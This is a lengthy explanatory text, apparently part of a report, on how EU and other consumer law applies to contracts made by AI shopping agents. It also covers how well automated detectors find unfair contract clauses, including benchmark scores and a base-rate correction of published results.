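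The answer also depends on the country. France and Belgium review negotiated terms too, as Article 8 of the 1993 *Unfair Contract Terms Directive (UCTD)* allows. A UK court could also still review the seven-day deadline. The negotiation might count as evidence of good faith, but it would not decide the case.

### The order button

Under Article 8(2) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, an online seller must ensure that consumers explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges them to pay. If the order involves a button, its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. Directly before the order, the seller must also show the main features of the product, the total price, the length of the contract and, if it renews automatically, how to end it. If the seller breaks the rule on acknowledgment, the contract does not bind the consumer.

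The CJEU applies this rule strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a guest booked four hotel rooms through Booking.com but did not turn up, and the hotel claimed €2,240. The guest had clicked a button that read "complete booking" in German. The court held that only the words on the button count, so a clear explanation elsewhere on the page could not make the contract binding. It left a German judge to decide whether people necessarily associate "booking" with an obligation to pay.

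*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (CERRE, 2026) describes as unresolved whether a consumer has acknowledged anything when their agent clicks a correctly labelled button. It summarises a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for CERRE, a Brussels think tank.

The acknowledgment is arguably valid because the usual attribution rule treats the agent's click as the user's. The seller also did what the law required and may not know that software pressed the button. If such orders didn't count, consumers could let their agents buy freely and then refuse to pay for anything they regretted.

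One argument against treating general permission as acknowledgment is that the button is there to make a person stop before spending money. Someone who told an agent in March to "keep my photos backed up" has not stopped to consider a one-year contract that the agent concludes in June. Article 8(2) also requires the acknowledgment when the consumer places the order, which is hard to reconcile with permission given months earlier.

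The problem is worse when an agent orders through an API, a direct connection between computer systems, because there is no button to label. According to CERRE's summary, complying with screen-based rules is "structurally impossible" in such cases. Most orders on Forter's network still go through a store's own pages, which at least include a correctly labelled button.

Asking the user to approve each purchase would remove much of the doubt, but possibly not all. The user usually gives approval on the agent's screen, while the seller bears the legal duty. If the agent's button is labelled only "Approve", a seller could lose the contract because of wording that another company chose. The UK has the same acknowledgment rule in regulations from 2013. In *AI shopping agents*, the law firm CMS calls the way UK consumer law applies to such agents "uncertain and untested".

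### When a machine has read everything

Much of consumer law assumes that people don't read the terms. An agent can read all of them, so a seller may argue that a consumer who uses an agent no longer needs the same protection.

American law is the most vulnerable to the argument that an agent's reading of the terms counts as the user's. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause partly because the notice about the terms was in tiny grey type that users could easily miss. An agent that reads the page's code can read such a notice whatever its size or color. If its reading counts as the user's, the seller can claim that the user had actual notice. The user would also find it harder to prove surprise, one of the main signs of procedural unconscionability.

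It is uncertain whether an agent's reading of the terms counts as the consumer's. A human agent's knowledge normally counts as the principal's, but that rule is about people, and courts regard software as a tool. It would be odd to say that someone knows the contents of a document because their computer has processed it. The case for treating the consumer as knowing about a clause is stronger if the agent reported it and the consumer approved the purchase anyway, and weaker if the agent noted "arbitration, clause 41" in an internal log that nobody opened. Such a log could still hurt the consumer's case, and developers should expect sellers to ask for it.

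Using an agent has less effect on lack of choice. An agent may understand every clause of the storage contract and still have no way to change any of them. If every other storage company has a similar clause, understanding it gives the user no better option. Evidence that the agent compared other plans would help the seller mainly if one of them lacked the clause.

European consumers are better protected because their rights don't depend on ignorance. In *Costea* (2015), the CJEU ruled that a lawyer could be a consumer when he borrowed money for private purposes, whatever he knew about contracts. A consumer with an expert agent is in a similar position. Understanding a clause also doesn't make it fair. Under the *Aziz* test, courts consider whether the seller could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the clause in individual negotiations, and a well-informed consumer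 might be more likely to refuse it.

The effect on transparency is less clear, because courts judge it from the average consumer's point of view. A seller might argue that the average consumer of 2030 has an agent to explain difficult clauses. Accepting this argument would reward sellers for badly written contracts and penalise people who shop without an agent. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) reports that Busch wanted new EU legislation to clarify the average-consumer standard for purchases through agents.

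### Model rules and Busch's proposals

The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit organisation, has produced the most detailed draft legislation, the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. It adopted the text in April 2025 after three years of work. An interim report in 2023 reviewed the main consumer directives and set out eight principles for adapting them to automated decisions.

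According to the European Law Institute, the 25 articles and their commentaries cover the design of digital assistants, the contract under which a consumer obtains one, contracts made by algorithms, and the supplier's liability to third parties. This scope is broader than attribution, which matters because a rule that binds the user to the agent's choices is easier to defend if the provider also has duties about how the agent works. The obligations vary with the size of the business.

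The model rules bind nobody unless legislators adopt them. The institute has since begun working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms for automated contracting. Its project page, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, says that companies could use these terms directly and regulators could treat them as a benchmark. If companies or regulators adopt them, the terms could have some effect before any new law does.

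Busch was one of the people who led the work on the model rules. His CERRE paper of July 2026 recommends three priorities for the EU:

1. Settle the foundations. Legislators should clarify whether contracts concluded through AI agents are valid and how consumer law applies to them.
2. Build compliance into the protocols that agents use for shopping. Information, consent and redress would then be part of the technical exchange between buyer and seller.
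3. Adapt the rules to the agent. One that asks before every purchase raises different problems from one that acts alone, and a marketplace's agent different problems from an independent one.

The second proposal could solve part of the order-button problem. A protocol might require both a message that the order costs money and proof that the user had approved this type of purchase. It could also carry the cancellation deadline in a format every agent can read. But a protocol can only transmit consent, so somebody still has to decide whether permission given in March is enough for a contract made in June.

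Busch thinks waiting is now riskier than acting too early, because companies and habits will be harder to change once the market has settled. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in how the EU regulates agents, were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series that includes Busch's paper, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

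The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but it is not yet law. The impact assessment draws on Busch's work, as Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, so Busch's support for the provisions on agents isn't an independent endorsement.

Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without needing a human to intervene. This definition is independent of the one in the EU's AI Act. The law firm Bristows, which Dolejš cites, says a simple program that reorders printer ink by a fixed rule could therefore qualify. An agent is still covered if its user approves every purchase.

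Article 26 applies to businesses that offer such systems to consumers, including retailers with their own shopping assistants. On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

- confirm every contract that the agent proposes
- confirm only certain contracts, using criteria such as a maximum price
- let the agent conclude contracts without confirmation.

The provider would have to record the choice on a durable medium, such as an email, and let the consumer change it at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to give the consumer the key information about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. For the photo plan, a useful criterion would be "ask me before accepting automatic renewal or arbitration". The proposal lets consumers set the criteria, but a provider that offers only a price limit would largely prevent them from doing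 so.

Regardless of the chosen setting, the agent must disclose and ask for confirmation if its provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest with the seller. William Fry regards this rule as a duty of loyalty written as a product requirement. An agent financed by subscriptions could therefore act alone, but one financed by commissions would have to ask each time. Muse, which Meta hopes to finance through transaction fees, might have to ask very often if those fees count as payment for proposing a contract.

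The proposal only partly answers the earlier questions. The third setting makes little sense unless a contract can bind a consumer who did not confirm it individually. That supports attributing the agent's acceptance to the consumer, and it suggests that prior permission can sometimes replace a click. Article 27 would relax information duties when both sides are automated. The recitals, which explain the articles that follow, state that using an agent does not waive consumer rights, even under full autonomy. This helps a consumer if the seller claims that the agent's reading of the terms removed the consumer's protection. It helps less with a negotiated clause, because the seller can argue that the directive never gave the consumer a right to challenge it.

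The Commission lists "fairness in contracts" among the subjects of the new rules, but only where the conduct counts as a commercial practice towards consumers. Practical measures include easier cancellation of digital subscriptions, action against unwanted automatic renewals and access to human customer service, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). These would help the storage customer at the end of the year, but the 1993 directive would remain the main test for the clauses on changes and arbitration. A companion proposal would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which contains the order-button rule, mainly to reduce administrative work for businesses.

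Article 26 does not cover financial services, so its confirmation rules would not apply to an agent that arranges a loan or an insurance policy. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many ideas in the proposal but leave open whether it would protect consumers well enough when they use AI agents.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, must still agree on a text and may change any of these provisions. The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this period as short for the amount of redesign involved. A one-year storage plan that an agent buys in December 2026 will almost certainly come up for renewal under existing law.

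## Finding suspect clauses in a contract

Before a consumer's agent can refuse a clause or bargain over it, the agent has to find it. The work has five steps:

1. Collect all the documents that form the contract.
2. Split them into clauses.
3. Label each clause as probably unfair or probably acceptable.
4. Attach a reason and a legal basis to each label.
5. Check for clauses that cause harm only in combination.

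Researchers have concentrated on clause detectors, which label suspect clauses. But even a perfect detector can't flag a clause in a document the agent never opened.

### The steps around the detector

A contract often extends over several web pages. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, collected 447 English documents containing the terms of 31 large online services, including 47 documents for TikTok Shop. Tsai, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them*, built a crawler that recognises such pages by looking for "refund policy", "shipping policy" and "payment terms", as well as "terms and conditions", in the links to them. The crawler collected terms from 8,979 of 40,148 English-language shopping sites. Some of the other sites may have had no terms, but an agent that finds no terms shouldn't assume there are none.

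The agent also has to work out which clauses apply to its user. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of the terms of generative AI services, argues that businesses should make this absolutely clear rather than leave consumers to investigate the law.

How a program splits a contract affects what it can detect. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018) splits contracts into single sentences. Ranucci and colleagues split documents at their headings and then into passages of up to 8,000 characters. Flagging a single sentence shows the user exactly where the problem is, while a passage is more likely to include the exceptions.

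One paragraph of Dropbox's terms required all court cases to be heard in San Francisco, which is clearly unfair to a European consumer. The next paragraph exempted people in countries, such as EU member states, whose laws let consumers sue in their local courts. A program that read only the first paragraph would wrongly flag it as unfair.

*Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) links related clauses by prompting a model to list a clause's explicit and implicit references to other clauses. But clauses can also interact without referring to each other. Tsai and colleagues found 152 sites whose terms made customers waive a Californian rule that protects people from giving up claims they don't know about. Of these sites, 92 also had another kind of unfavourable financial term, which the waiver could make harder to dispute.

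A good reason for a label lets the user check it. Ranucci and colleagues, who were labelling types of banned content rather than unfair terms, had GPT-4.1 quote the words that supported each label and explain its choice. Quoting makes an invented clause easy to catch, but a real quotation can still carry the wrong label. In a check of 75 passages, only 30% of the model's labels matched those of a human reader. The check used only one reader, who had no formal legal training, so some of the mismatches may not be model errors.

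Models can also misread the law. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares how two models turned Article 3 of the EU's 1993 directive into formal logic. The two versions differ on when a term counts as not individually negotiated. GLM-5.1's version requires either the rule on advance drafting or the rule on the seller's burden of proof to apply, while Kimi-K2.5's requires both. Agents using different versions could reach different conclusions about whether the directive covers the same clause, which is a good reason to have a lawyer check the logic before agents use it.

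### CLAUDETTE

Many later detectors build on CLAUDETTE, developed by a group of lawyers and computer scientists in Italy. The group collected the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including Dropbox, Netflix, Spotify and Uber. It chose the latest versions for European customers, which can differ a lot from those for everyone else. Twitter's terms for EU residents, for example, had no clauses on arbitration, courts or governing law.

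Annotators then looked for eight categories of clause:

| Category | What the clause does | Suspect clauses | Contracts (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | Limits what the provider must pay for harm | 296 | 49 |
| Unilateral termination | Lets the provider suspend or end the service | 236 | 48 |
| Unilateral change | Lets the provider change the terms or the service | 188 | 49 |
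| Content removal | Lets the provider delete the user's content | 118 | 45 |
| Contract by using | Treats use of the service as acceptance | 117 | 48 |
| Choice of law | Names the law that governs the contract | 70 | 47 |
| Jurisdiction | Names the court that hears disputes | 68 | 40 |
| Arbitration | Sends disputes to arbitration | 44 | 28 |

Each clause in these categories received a grade of 1 (clearly fair), 2 (potentially unfair) or 3 (clearly unfair). Of the 12,011 sentences in the contracts, 1,032 (8.6%) contained a potentially or clearly unfair clause. The share ranged from 3.3% in Microsoft's terms to 16.2% in TrueCaller's.

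The group trained several kinds of program to find these sentences. The best single design used support vector machines, an older technique that learns to separate two groups of examples, here mainly by their words and word pairs. The group trained one machine for each of the eight categories and flagged a sentence if any machine did. It tested the design on each contract in turn after training on all the others. Precision was 81% and recall was 78%.

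Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single score called F1, which is high only if both are high. The eight machines scored 0.78, and a vote among five different programs scored 0.81. A program that flagged every sentence scored 0.22. The neural networks of the time did worse than the word-based methods, possibly because they had too few examples to learn from.

Some of the word pairs that best identified suspect clauses were "sole discretion", "any time" and "we may". These phrases appear in all kinds of contracts, which helps a detector trained on only 50 contracts. But a company can easily write a one-sided clause without them.

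### What the annotators labelled

CLAUDETTE's labels record how fair its annotators judged each clause to be under EU law. No court had ruled on most of the clauses. Lippi and colleagues point out that a clause is certain to be unfair only if a competent institution, such as a court, has ruled that it is.

The annotators marked clauses that forced consumers to sue in another city or country as clearly unfair because the CJEU had already ruled against such clauses. They always marked clauses allowing unilateral changes as potentially unfair. The directive's Annex has several similar examples, but according to Lippi and colleagues, the CJEU had not yet ruled on the question. It had also never assessed a clause that treats use of a service as acceptance of the terms.

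None of the 50 contracts made arbitration fully optional, so all their arbitration clauses were at least potentially unfair. A clause was clearly unfair if arbitration took place outside the consumer's home country or the arbitrator didn't have to apply the law.

Some grades also depend on facts outside the clause. For example, a clause that lets either side end the contract might be fair for one service but unfair for another where the customer would lose purchased apps or an email address.

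Lippi and colleagues designed CLAUDETTE to help consumer organisations prepare legal cases. The program would search the contracts, and a senior lawyer would assess the clauses it flagged. A consumer's agent usually has no lawyer to do this. In 2019, Lagioia and colleagues extended CLAUDETTE to give legal reasons for its flags, according to *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective* (2023).

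Later researchers often dropped the grades. *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), for example, merges "potentially unfair" and "clearly unfair" into one label. A detector trained on this version can't distinguish a clause courts have already ruled unfair from one they have never considered.

### The UNFAIR-ToS benchmark

*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a collection of seven English legal datasets, made CLAUDETTE's data a standard test for language models. Its version, UNFAIR-ToS, has 9,414 sentences from the same 50 contracts. A model reads one sentence at a time and labels it with whichever of the eight categories apply, if any. The training set has 5,532 sentences from contracts dated 2006 to 2016, and the test set has 1,607 sentences from 2017.

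Chalkidis and colleagues report two versions of F1. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so the many harmless sentences dominate it. Macro-F1 gives every category equal weight, including rare ones such as arbitration. A support vector machine scored 94.7 out of 100 on micro-F1 but only 75.0 on macro-F1. The best model, Legal-BERT, scored 96.0 and 83.0. Anyone choosing a detector therefore needs to know which score its developer is quoting.

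The benchmark has no human score, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 83 and 100 comes from the models' mistakes and how much from clauses on which experts would disagree.

### Three ways to build a detector

**Training a small model.** Legal-BERT is a language model with 110 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. Its developers first trained it on laws, court cases and contracts. Chalkidis and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled sentences. A model of this size takes little compute to run, but it learns only the categories in its training data and tends to be less accurate on unfamiliar contracts. Each legal system also needs its own labels. For *AGB-DE* (Braun and Matthes, 2024), for example, legal experts marked potentially void clauses in German consumer contracts. *Text to Trust* (2025) compares fine-tuning with giving a model written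 instructions.

A developer can describe the suspect categories in ordinary language and ask a general model to apply them. *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (2023) describes an early test of this method, in which ChatGPT received sentences from UNFAIR-ToS with a question and a list of possible labels. The method needs no training data, and the developer can add a category by describing it in another sentence.

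General models often flag too many clauses. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, a written summary of CLAUDETTE's eight categories and tested it on 350 clauses from UNFAIR-ToS. The model found 95% of the unfair clauses, but only 69% of its flags were correct. It flagged about half of the lawful clauses on liability and the scope of the service, and 29% of the lawful notices about contract updates.

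**Giving a general model rules learned from examples.** Badhe and Tiwari's method, LEDGER, leaves the model and the written summary unchanged and adds a short list of rules, which they call a decision playbook. LEDGER produces the playbook as follows:

1. The lightweight model labels 480 training clauses using only the summary.
2. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, studies the mistakes and writes rules to correct them. Exceptions come before violations, and every rule states when not to apply it.
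3. The lightweight model labels the clauses again and names the rules it used. LEDGER counts how many mistakes each rule fixed and how many correct answers it spoiled.
4. LEDGER keeps the reliable rules, has the stronger model rewrite the weaker ones and deletes those that are unused or harmful. It uses another 200 clauses to help choose the best version.

One exception accepts a clause that gives users the right to close their own account. Another rule flags a clause that lets the provider change the terms or the price on its own, unless the clause only explains the reasons for updates. Simply listing corrections can cause more mistakes than it fixes. When Badhe and Tiwari tried this on a hate-speech dataset, the list fixed 89 mistakes but introduced 96.

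For UNFAIR-ToS, the final playbook had 11 rules and raised macro-F1 from 74.9 to 86.0, fixing 46 mistakes and introducing nine. Judging from the published scores, false alarms fell from 74 to 33 among the 179 acceptable clauses, while missed clauses rose from nine to 16 among the 171 unfair ones. A user determined to avoid arbitration might prefer the original instructions despite the extra false alarms.

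The improvement is large, but about half of the clauses in the test were unfair, compared with 11% in the full UNFAIR-ToS test data. With the same error rates on the full data, only about 37% of flagged clauses would actually be unfair. The real figure would probably be higher, because Badhe and Tiwari chose acceptable clauses for their suspicious wording. Their score of 86.0 is not comparable with Legal-BERT's 83.0, because they used a different selection of clauses and merged the eight categories into two groups.

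The playbook is easier to inspect than a trained model. The lightweight model named a rule for 88% of its labels, and a lawyer could read all 11 rules in a few minutes. However, the model may not have followed the rule it named. The rules also reflect how CLAUDETTE's annotators labelled clauses, so a better score means closer agreement with the annotators, not necessarily with a court.

### Unfavourable financial terms on shopping sites

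CLAUDETTE's categories suit online platforms, where people often pay nothing. Tsai and colleagues looked instead for terms that cost shoppers money. One site in their study offered a gadget for the price of shipping, but its terms also included an $86-a-month fitness app subscription that the payment page did not mention.

The study covers 1.8 million terms from 8,251 shopping sites among the world's 100,000 most popular websites, plus a smaller set from fraudulent-shop datasets. Tsai and colleagues grouped similar terms with the help of GPT-4o and sorted the unfavourable ones into 22 types. These fall into four categories:

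- purchase and billing, such as a subscription that starts automatically after a free trial
- post-purchase, such as restocking fees and refunds paid only in coupons
- termination and account recovery, such as losing a balance when an account is inactive
- legal terms, such as a waiver of class actions.

They judged terms by the US Federal Trade Commission's definition of an unfair practice, which is one that causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. They did not assess whether the terms were legally valid. One of their categories covers terms that make customers pay for return shipping, which EU law generally allows when a customer changes their mind, if the seller has told them beforehand. An agent should therefore describe such a term as costly rather than unlawful.

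Forty-two percent of the popular shopping sites had at least one unfavourable financial term, not counting legal terms. The share in the fraudulent-shop datasets was only slightly higher, at 47% with legal terms included, so avoiding dubious shops offers little protection. About two-thirds of the unfavourable terms on the popular sites concerned cancellations, returns or refunds after the purchase.

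TermLens is a browser extension that sends a shop's terms to a language model to detect unfavourable ones. If the shopper is on a payment page, it shows only the unfavourable terms that the page doesn't disclose. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 244 labelled terms achieved an F1 of 94.6% on 245 others. It caught 92% of the unfavourable terms and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 59% of the harmless terms when given a one-sentence definition of unfavourable terms, and 34% when given a description of the different types.

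About half of the terms in this test were unfavourable, but TermLens flagged only 0.5% of terms in the full collection. Wrongly flagging 2.3% of that collection would have produced about 44,000 false alarms, more than four times its total of 10,150 flags. It must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of ordinary terms, but the test can't be used to determine how many of the 10,150 flags were correct. TermLens also relies on the terms containing no text planted to mislead the model.

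### The storage contract in the pipeline

Suppose the photo-storage company's terms tell customers to cancel "in time", while a separate billing policy sets the deadline at 60 days before renewal. The agent has to collect both pages. It then splits the contract into clauses and compares the three suspect ones with the categories from each system:

| Clause | CLAUDETTE | Decision playbook | Harmful Terms |
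|---|---|---|---|
| Seller may change price and terms by posting them online | Unilateral change, potentially unfair | Unfair | No exact match |
| Contract renews for another year unless the customer cancels in time | No category | No rule | No exact match |
| Disputes go to arbitration | Arbitration, at least potentially unfair | Unfair | Matches only if it also rules out class actions |

An automatic renewal clause fits none of CLAUDETTE's eight categories. It doesn't let the company change the terms or end the service, and it has nothing to do with courts or liability. Even a detector that had learned the categories perfectly would miss it. The decision playbook inherits this gap. Its written summary lists cancellation procedures for users among the acceptable clauses, so a model might label the renewal clause as harmless.

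The Harmful Terms study comes closer, with one type for subscriptions added to another purchase and one for subscriptions that follow a free trial. But the customer chose the photo plan and paid for it from the start. A general model might match the clause to these similar types or classify it as an ordinary billing term.

Asking about a clause directly is more reliable than relying on a match. *ContractEval* (2025) gives a model the whole contract and a set of questions, and asks it to return the sentences that answer each one or reply "no related clause". Its categories come from business contracts and include "Renewal Term". A consumer's agent could ask in the same way whether the contract renews automatically, for how long, and by when the customer must cancel. The answers would show where the clause is but not whether it is fair.

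For the legal basis, the agent could cite the Annex entry on unreasonably early deadlines and any national rule on renewals.

The agent still has to read the renewal and change clauses together. If the company posts a higher price 30 days before renewal, the customer's deadline to cancel will have passed a month earlier, and the customer will owe another year at a price they had no chance to refuse.

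## Accuracy on contracts unlike the training data

A clause detector's published score is measured on one set of test clauses, which usually come from the same collection as its training data. A consumer's agent will read other contracts, such as a Polish gym membership, a lease or the terms a web shop rewrote last week. These can differ from the training data in subject, law, language, wording and base rate (the share of clauses the detector should flag). Researchers have measured some of these differences much better than others. The effect of the base rate is the easiest to calculate.

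### Why the base rate matters

Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfair clauses and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. If 50 of 100 test clauses are unfair, it flags 45 unfair clauses and 5 acceptable ones, so its precision is 90%. If only 11 of the 100 are unfair, it flags about 10 unfair clauses and 9 acceptable ones. Its precision drops to 53% because there are more acceptable clauses to flag wrongly, even though its error rates are the same.

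The general formula uses b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of acceptable clauses that the detector wrongly flags:

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Base rates differ a lot even among similar contracts. In the contracts that Lippi and colleagues labelled, they ranged from 3.3% to 16.2%. Over that range, the precision of the detector in this example would go from 23% to 64%.

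Detection is even harder on shopping sites. Tsai and colleagues flagged 0.5% of terms. If that is close to the true base rate, a detector with 92% recall would be wrong in most of its flags if it flagged more than about one in 200 harmless terms.

### The two base rates in Text to Trust

*Text to Trust* shows how easily a base rate can distort a comparison. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst trained BERT, a small language model, on equal numbers of fair and unfair clauses from CLAUDETTE. They also gave five OpenAI models written instructions that listed the types of unfair clause. BERT achieved an F1 of 89%, while the best OpenAI model, o3-mini, scored 58%.

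A developer would naturally choose BERT on these figures. The paper describes a single test set for all the models, but the published scores can't come from a single set. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the base rate, as this reconstruction shows:

1. Missed unfair clauses make up b × (1 − recall) of all clauses.
2. False flags make up b × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision of all clauses.
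3. These are the only two kinds of error, so they add up to 1 − accuracy.

Solving for the base rate gives:

b = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

BERT had an accuracy of 88.86%, with precision and recall both at 89.20%. For o3-mini, accuracy was 85.67%, precision 42.73% and recall 91.26%. The results are:

- BERT: b = 0.1114 ÷ (0.1080 + 0.1080) = 0.516, or about 52%
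- o3-mini: b = 0.1433 ÷ (0.0874 + 1.2231) = 0.109, or about 11%

BERT's scores are consistent with a test on 413 clauses, a fifth of the balanced subset, in which it would have caught 190 of the 213 unfair clauses and wrongly flagged 23 fair ones. The scores for o3-mini are consistent with a test on 942 clauses, a tenth of the full dataset of 9,414, with its natural mix of fair and unfair clauses. In that test, o3-mini would have caught 94 of the 103 unfair clauses and wrongly flagged 126 fair ones.

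A like-for-like comparison applies BERT's original error rates to o3-mini's 942 clauses. BERT would then catch 92 of the 103 unfair clauses and wrongly flag 11.5% of the 839 acceptable ones, or about 96. Its precision would be 92 ÷ (92 + 96), or 49%.

| | BERT, as published | BERT at 11% (reconstruction) | o3-mini, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reconstruction) | 52% | 11% | 11% |
| Recall | 89% | 89% | 91% |
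| Acceptable clauses wrongly flagged (reconstruction) | 11.5% | 11.5% | 15% |
| Precision | 89% | 49% | 43% |
| F1 | 89% | 63% | 58% |

The gap in F1 shrinks from 31 points to about five. The reverse calculation gives a similar result. On BERT's balanced test, o3-mini would have scored about 89%, level with BERT.

The reconstruction assumes that BERT would make errors at the same rates on the full mix of clauses as on the balanced subset, which is reasonable because the researchers chose the subset's fair clauses at random. The result doesn't show how well fine-tuning works in general, because a BERT model trained on the natural mix would probably flag fewer clauses, with better precision and somewhat lower recall.

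The correction reverses one ranking. SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal texts, had a published F1 of 84%, far higher than any of the five OpenAI models. Its scores imply a base rate of about 47%. At a base rate of 11%, its precision would fall to 28% and its F1 to 43%, slightly below all five.

### A test without correct answers

The Amherst researchers also ran BERT on 937 English clauses from a large collection of scraped websites, and it flagged 188. They present this as confirmation that the model is robust under real-world conditions, but nobody had labelled the clauses, so the test can't show how many flags were right or how many unfair clauses BERT missed.

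According to the paper, 152 of the 188 flagged clauses (about 80%) probably came from genuine terms of service. This doesn't show how many of the clauses were unfair, because genuine terms of service can also contain fair clauses.

BERT could flag the same number of clauses at very different levels of accuracy. If it kept its earlier error rates and 11% of the clauses were unfair, it would flag about 188, 92 correctly and 96 wrongly. If none of the clauses were unfair and BERT wrongly flagged a fifth of them, it would also flag about 188. A person would have to label the clauses to tell these cases apart.

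### Flags and misses in a contract of 150 clauses

The table applies the reconstructed error rates to a contract of 150 clauses, 16 of them unfair (a base rate of about 11%), because percentages alone don't show how much work a detector creates. It also includes the lightweight Gemini model that Badhe and Tiwari tested in November 2026, with and without its playbook of learned rules. All figures are rounded.

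| Detector | Correct flags | False flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14 | 15 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 15 | 20 | 1 |
| SaulLM-7B | 16 | 42 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, written summary only | 15 | 55 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with playbook | 15 | 25 | 1 |

The Gemini rows probably overstate the false flags, because an ordinary contract has fewer suspiciously worded clauses than that test.

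All five detectors find nearly all the unfair clauses, and they differ mainly in how many acceptable ones they also flag. BERT would produce about 29 flags, half of them wrong. A user could skim 29 clauses, though few would do it for every purchase. If an agent acts on flags without asking the user, each false flag might make it reject a good contract.

The photo-storage contract has 60 clauses, three of them unfair. A detector with BERT's error rates would wrongly flag about seven of the 57 fair clauses. It would also probably miss one of the unfair ones, the renewal clause, which fits none of CLAUDETTE's categories. The user would see about nine flags, two of them correct.

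### Other types of contract

Most detectors were trained on the terms of online platforms. *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection* (Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind CLAUDETTE, is the broadest recent test. It used 142 contracts from sectors including games, travel, health, shopping and payments. About 8% of the 37,895 sentences were potentially or clearly unfair. The group trained models on 85 contracts, tuned them on 35 and tested them on 22.

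Scores were lower than on the original 50 contracts. Legal-BERT's macro-F1 fell from 83.0 on the UNFAIR-ToS benchmark to 76.9 on this dataset, and the word-based support vector machine's fell from 75.0 to 61.0. Part of the drop may come from a ninth category, for clauses that make the privacy policy part of the contract. But the word-based method's score fell more than twice as much as Legal-BERT's, which is expected if different sectors express similar clauses in different words.

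Panarelli and colleagues also tested seven general models that anyone can download, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The best of these, Qwen-32B, scored 72, while the best fine-tuned model scored 78. This six-point gap, measured on a natural mix of clauses, is close to the gap reconstructed for *Text to Trust*.

Qwen-32B reached 72 only when the researchers asked it first which categories a clause belonged to and then whether the clause was unfair. With a single prompt for both questions, it scored 49. The smaller models often flagged sentences that merely described a procedure, such as one from the meditation app Headspace that names the law governing its arbitration clause and the association that runs the arbitration.

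The average also hides weak categories. Qwen-32B and the two best fine-tuned models all scored at least 90 on clauses about which court or law applies, but between 48 and 67 on arbitration. For a user who mainly wants to avoid arbitration, the arbitration score is more useful than the overall one.

These test contracts came from the same sectors as the training contracts. Tsai and colleagues likewise took their training and test terms from a single collection of shopping sites. Neither study trained a detector on one type of contract and tested it on another, and neither reports separate results for loans, tenancies or insurance policies.

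A detector trained on online terms would probably do worse on other kinds of contract, partly because it would lack categories for some of their clauses. Leases contain clauses on deposits and repairs, and insurance policies have exclusions and deadlines for claims. The 18.75% interest on late payments in *Aziz* would not fit any of CLAUDETTE's categories either. A general model could at least be given a description of these clauses, but the tests on online terms do not show how well it would judge them.

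### Other countries and their laws

A label that is right for a clause in one country can be wrong for the same clause in another. The photo plan's arbitration clause is probably unfair in the EU but usually enforceable in the US, so a detector that had learned CLAUDETTE's labels perfectly would give an American user a misleading warning.

AGB-DE, a German dataset of 3,764 consumer contract clauses by Braun and Matthes, gives an idea of how hard it is to apply a specific country's law. According to the instructions quoted in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators marked a clause as potentially void if they thought a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge it in court. Whether a challenge would succeed is closer to what a user would ask than whether a clause resembles a suspect category.

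Braun and Matthes created a more balanced version of the data by removing many of the valid clauses. Even on that version, BERT's F1 was only 54% and GPT-2's was 52%. These results date from 2024, and the models are older. The contracts and labels also differ from those in *Text to Trust*, so the gap from BERT's 89% there does not measure the effect of German law alone. But the results show that a high score on English platform terms is weak evidence of how well the same type of model will do on German consumer contracts.

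A contract that covers several countries may list one court for Americans and another for Europeans, so the detector has to identify which line applies to the user. *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages* (Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues, 2024) found that such contracts produced a larger share of the false alarms on courts and governing law. An agent with access to the user's location could remove the irrelevant lines before running the detector.

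### Other languages

In the most recent test across languages, the wording of the instructions affected the results more than the language of the contract did. For *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025), Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash label 300 clauses each in English, German, Italian and Polish as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair.

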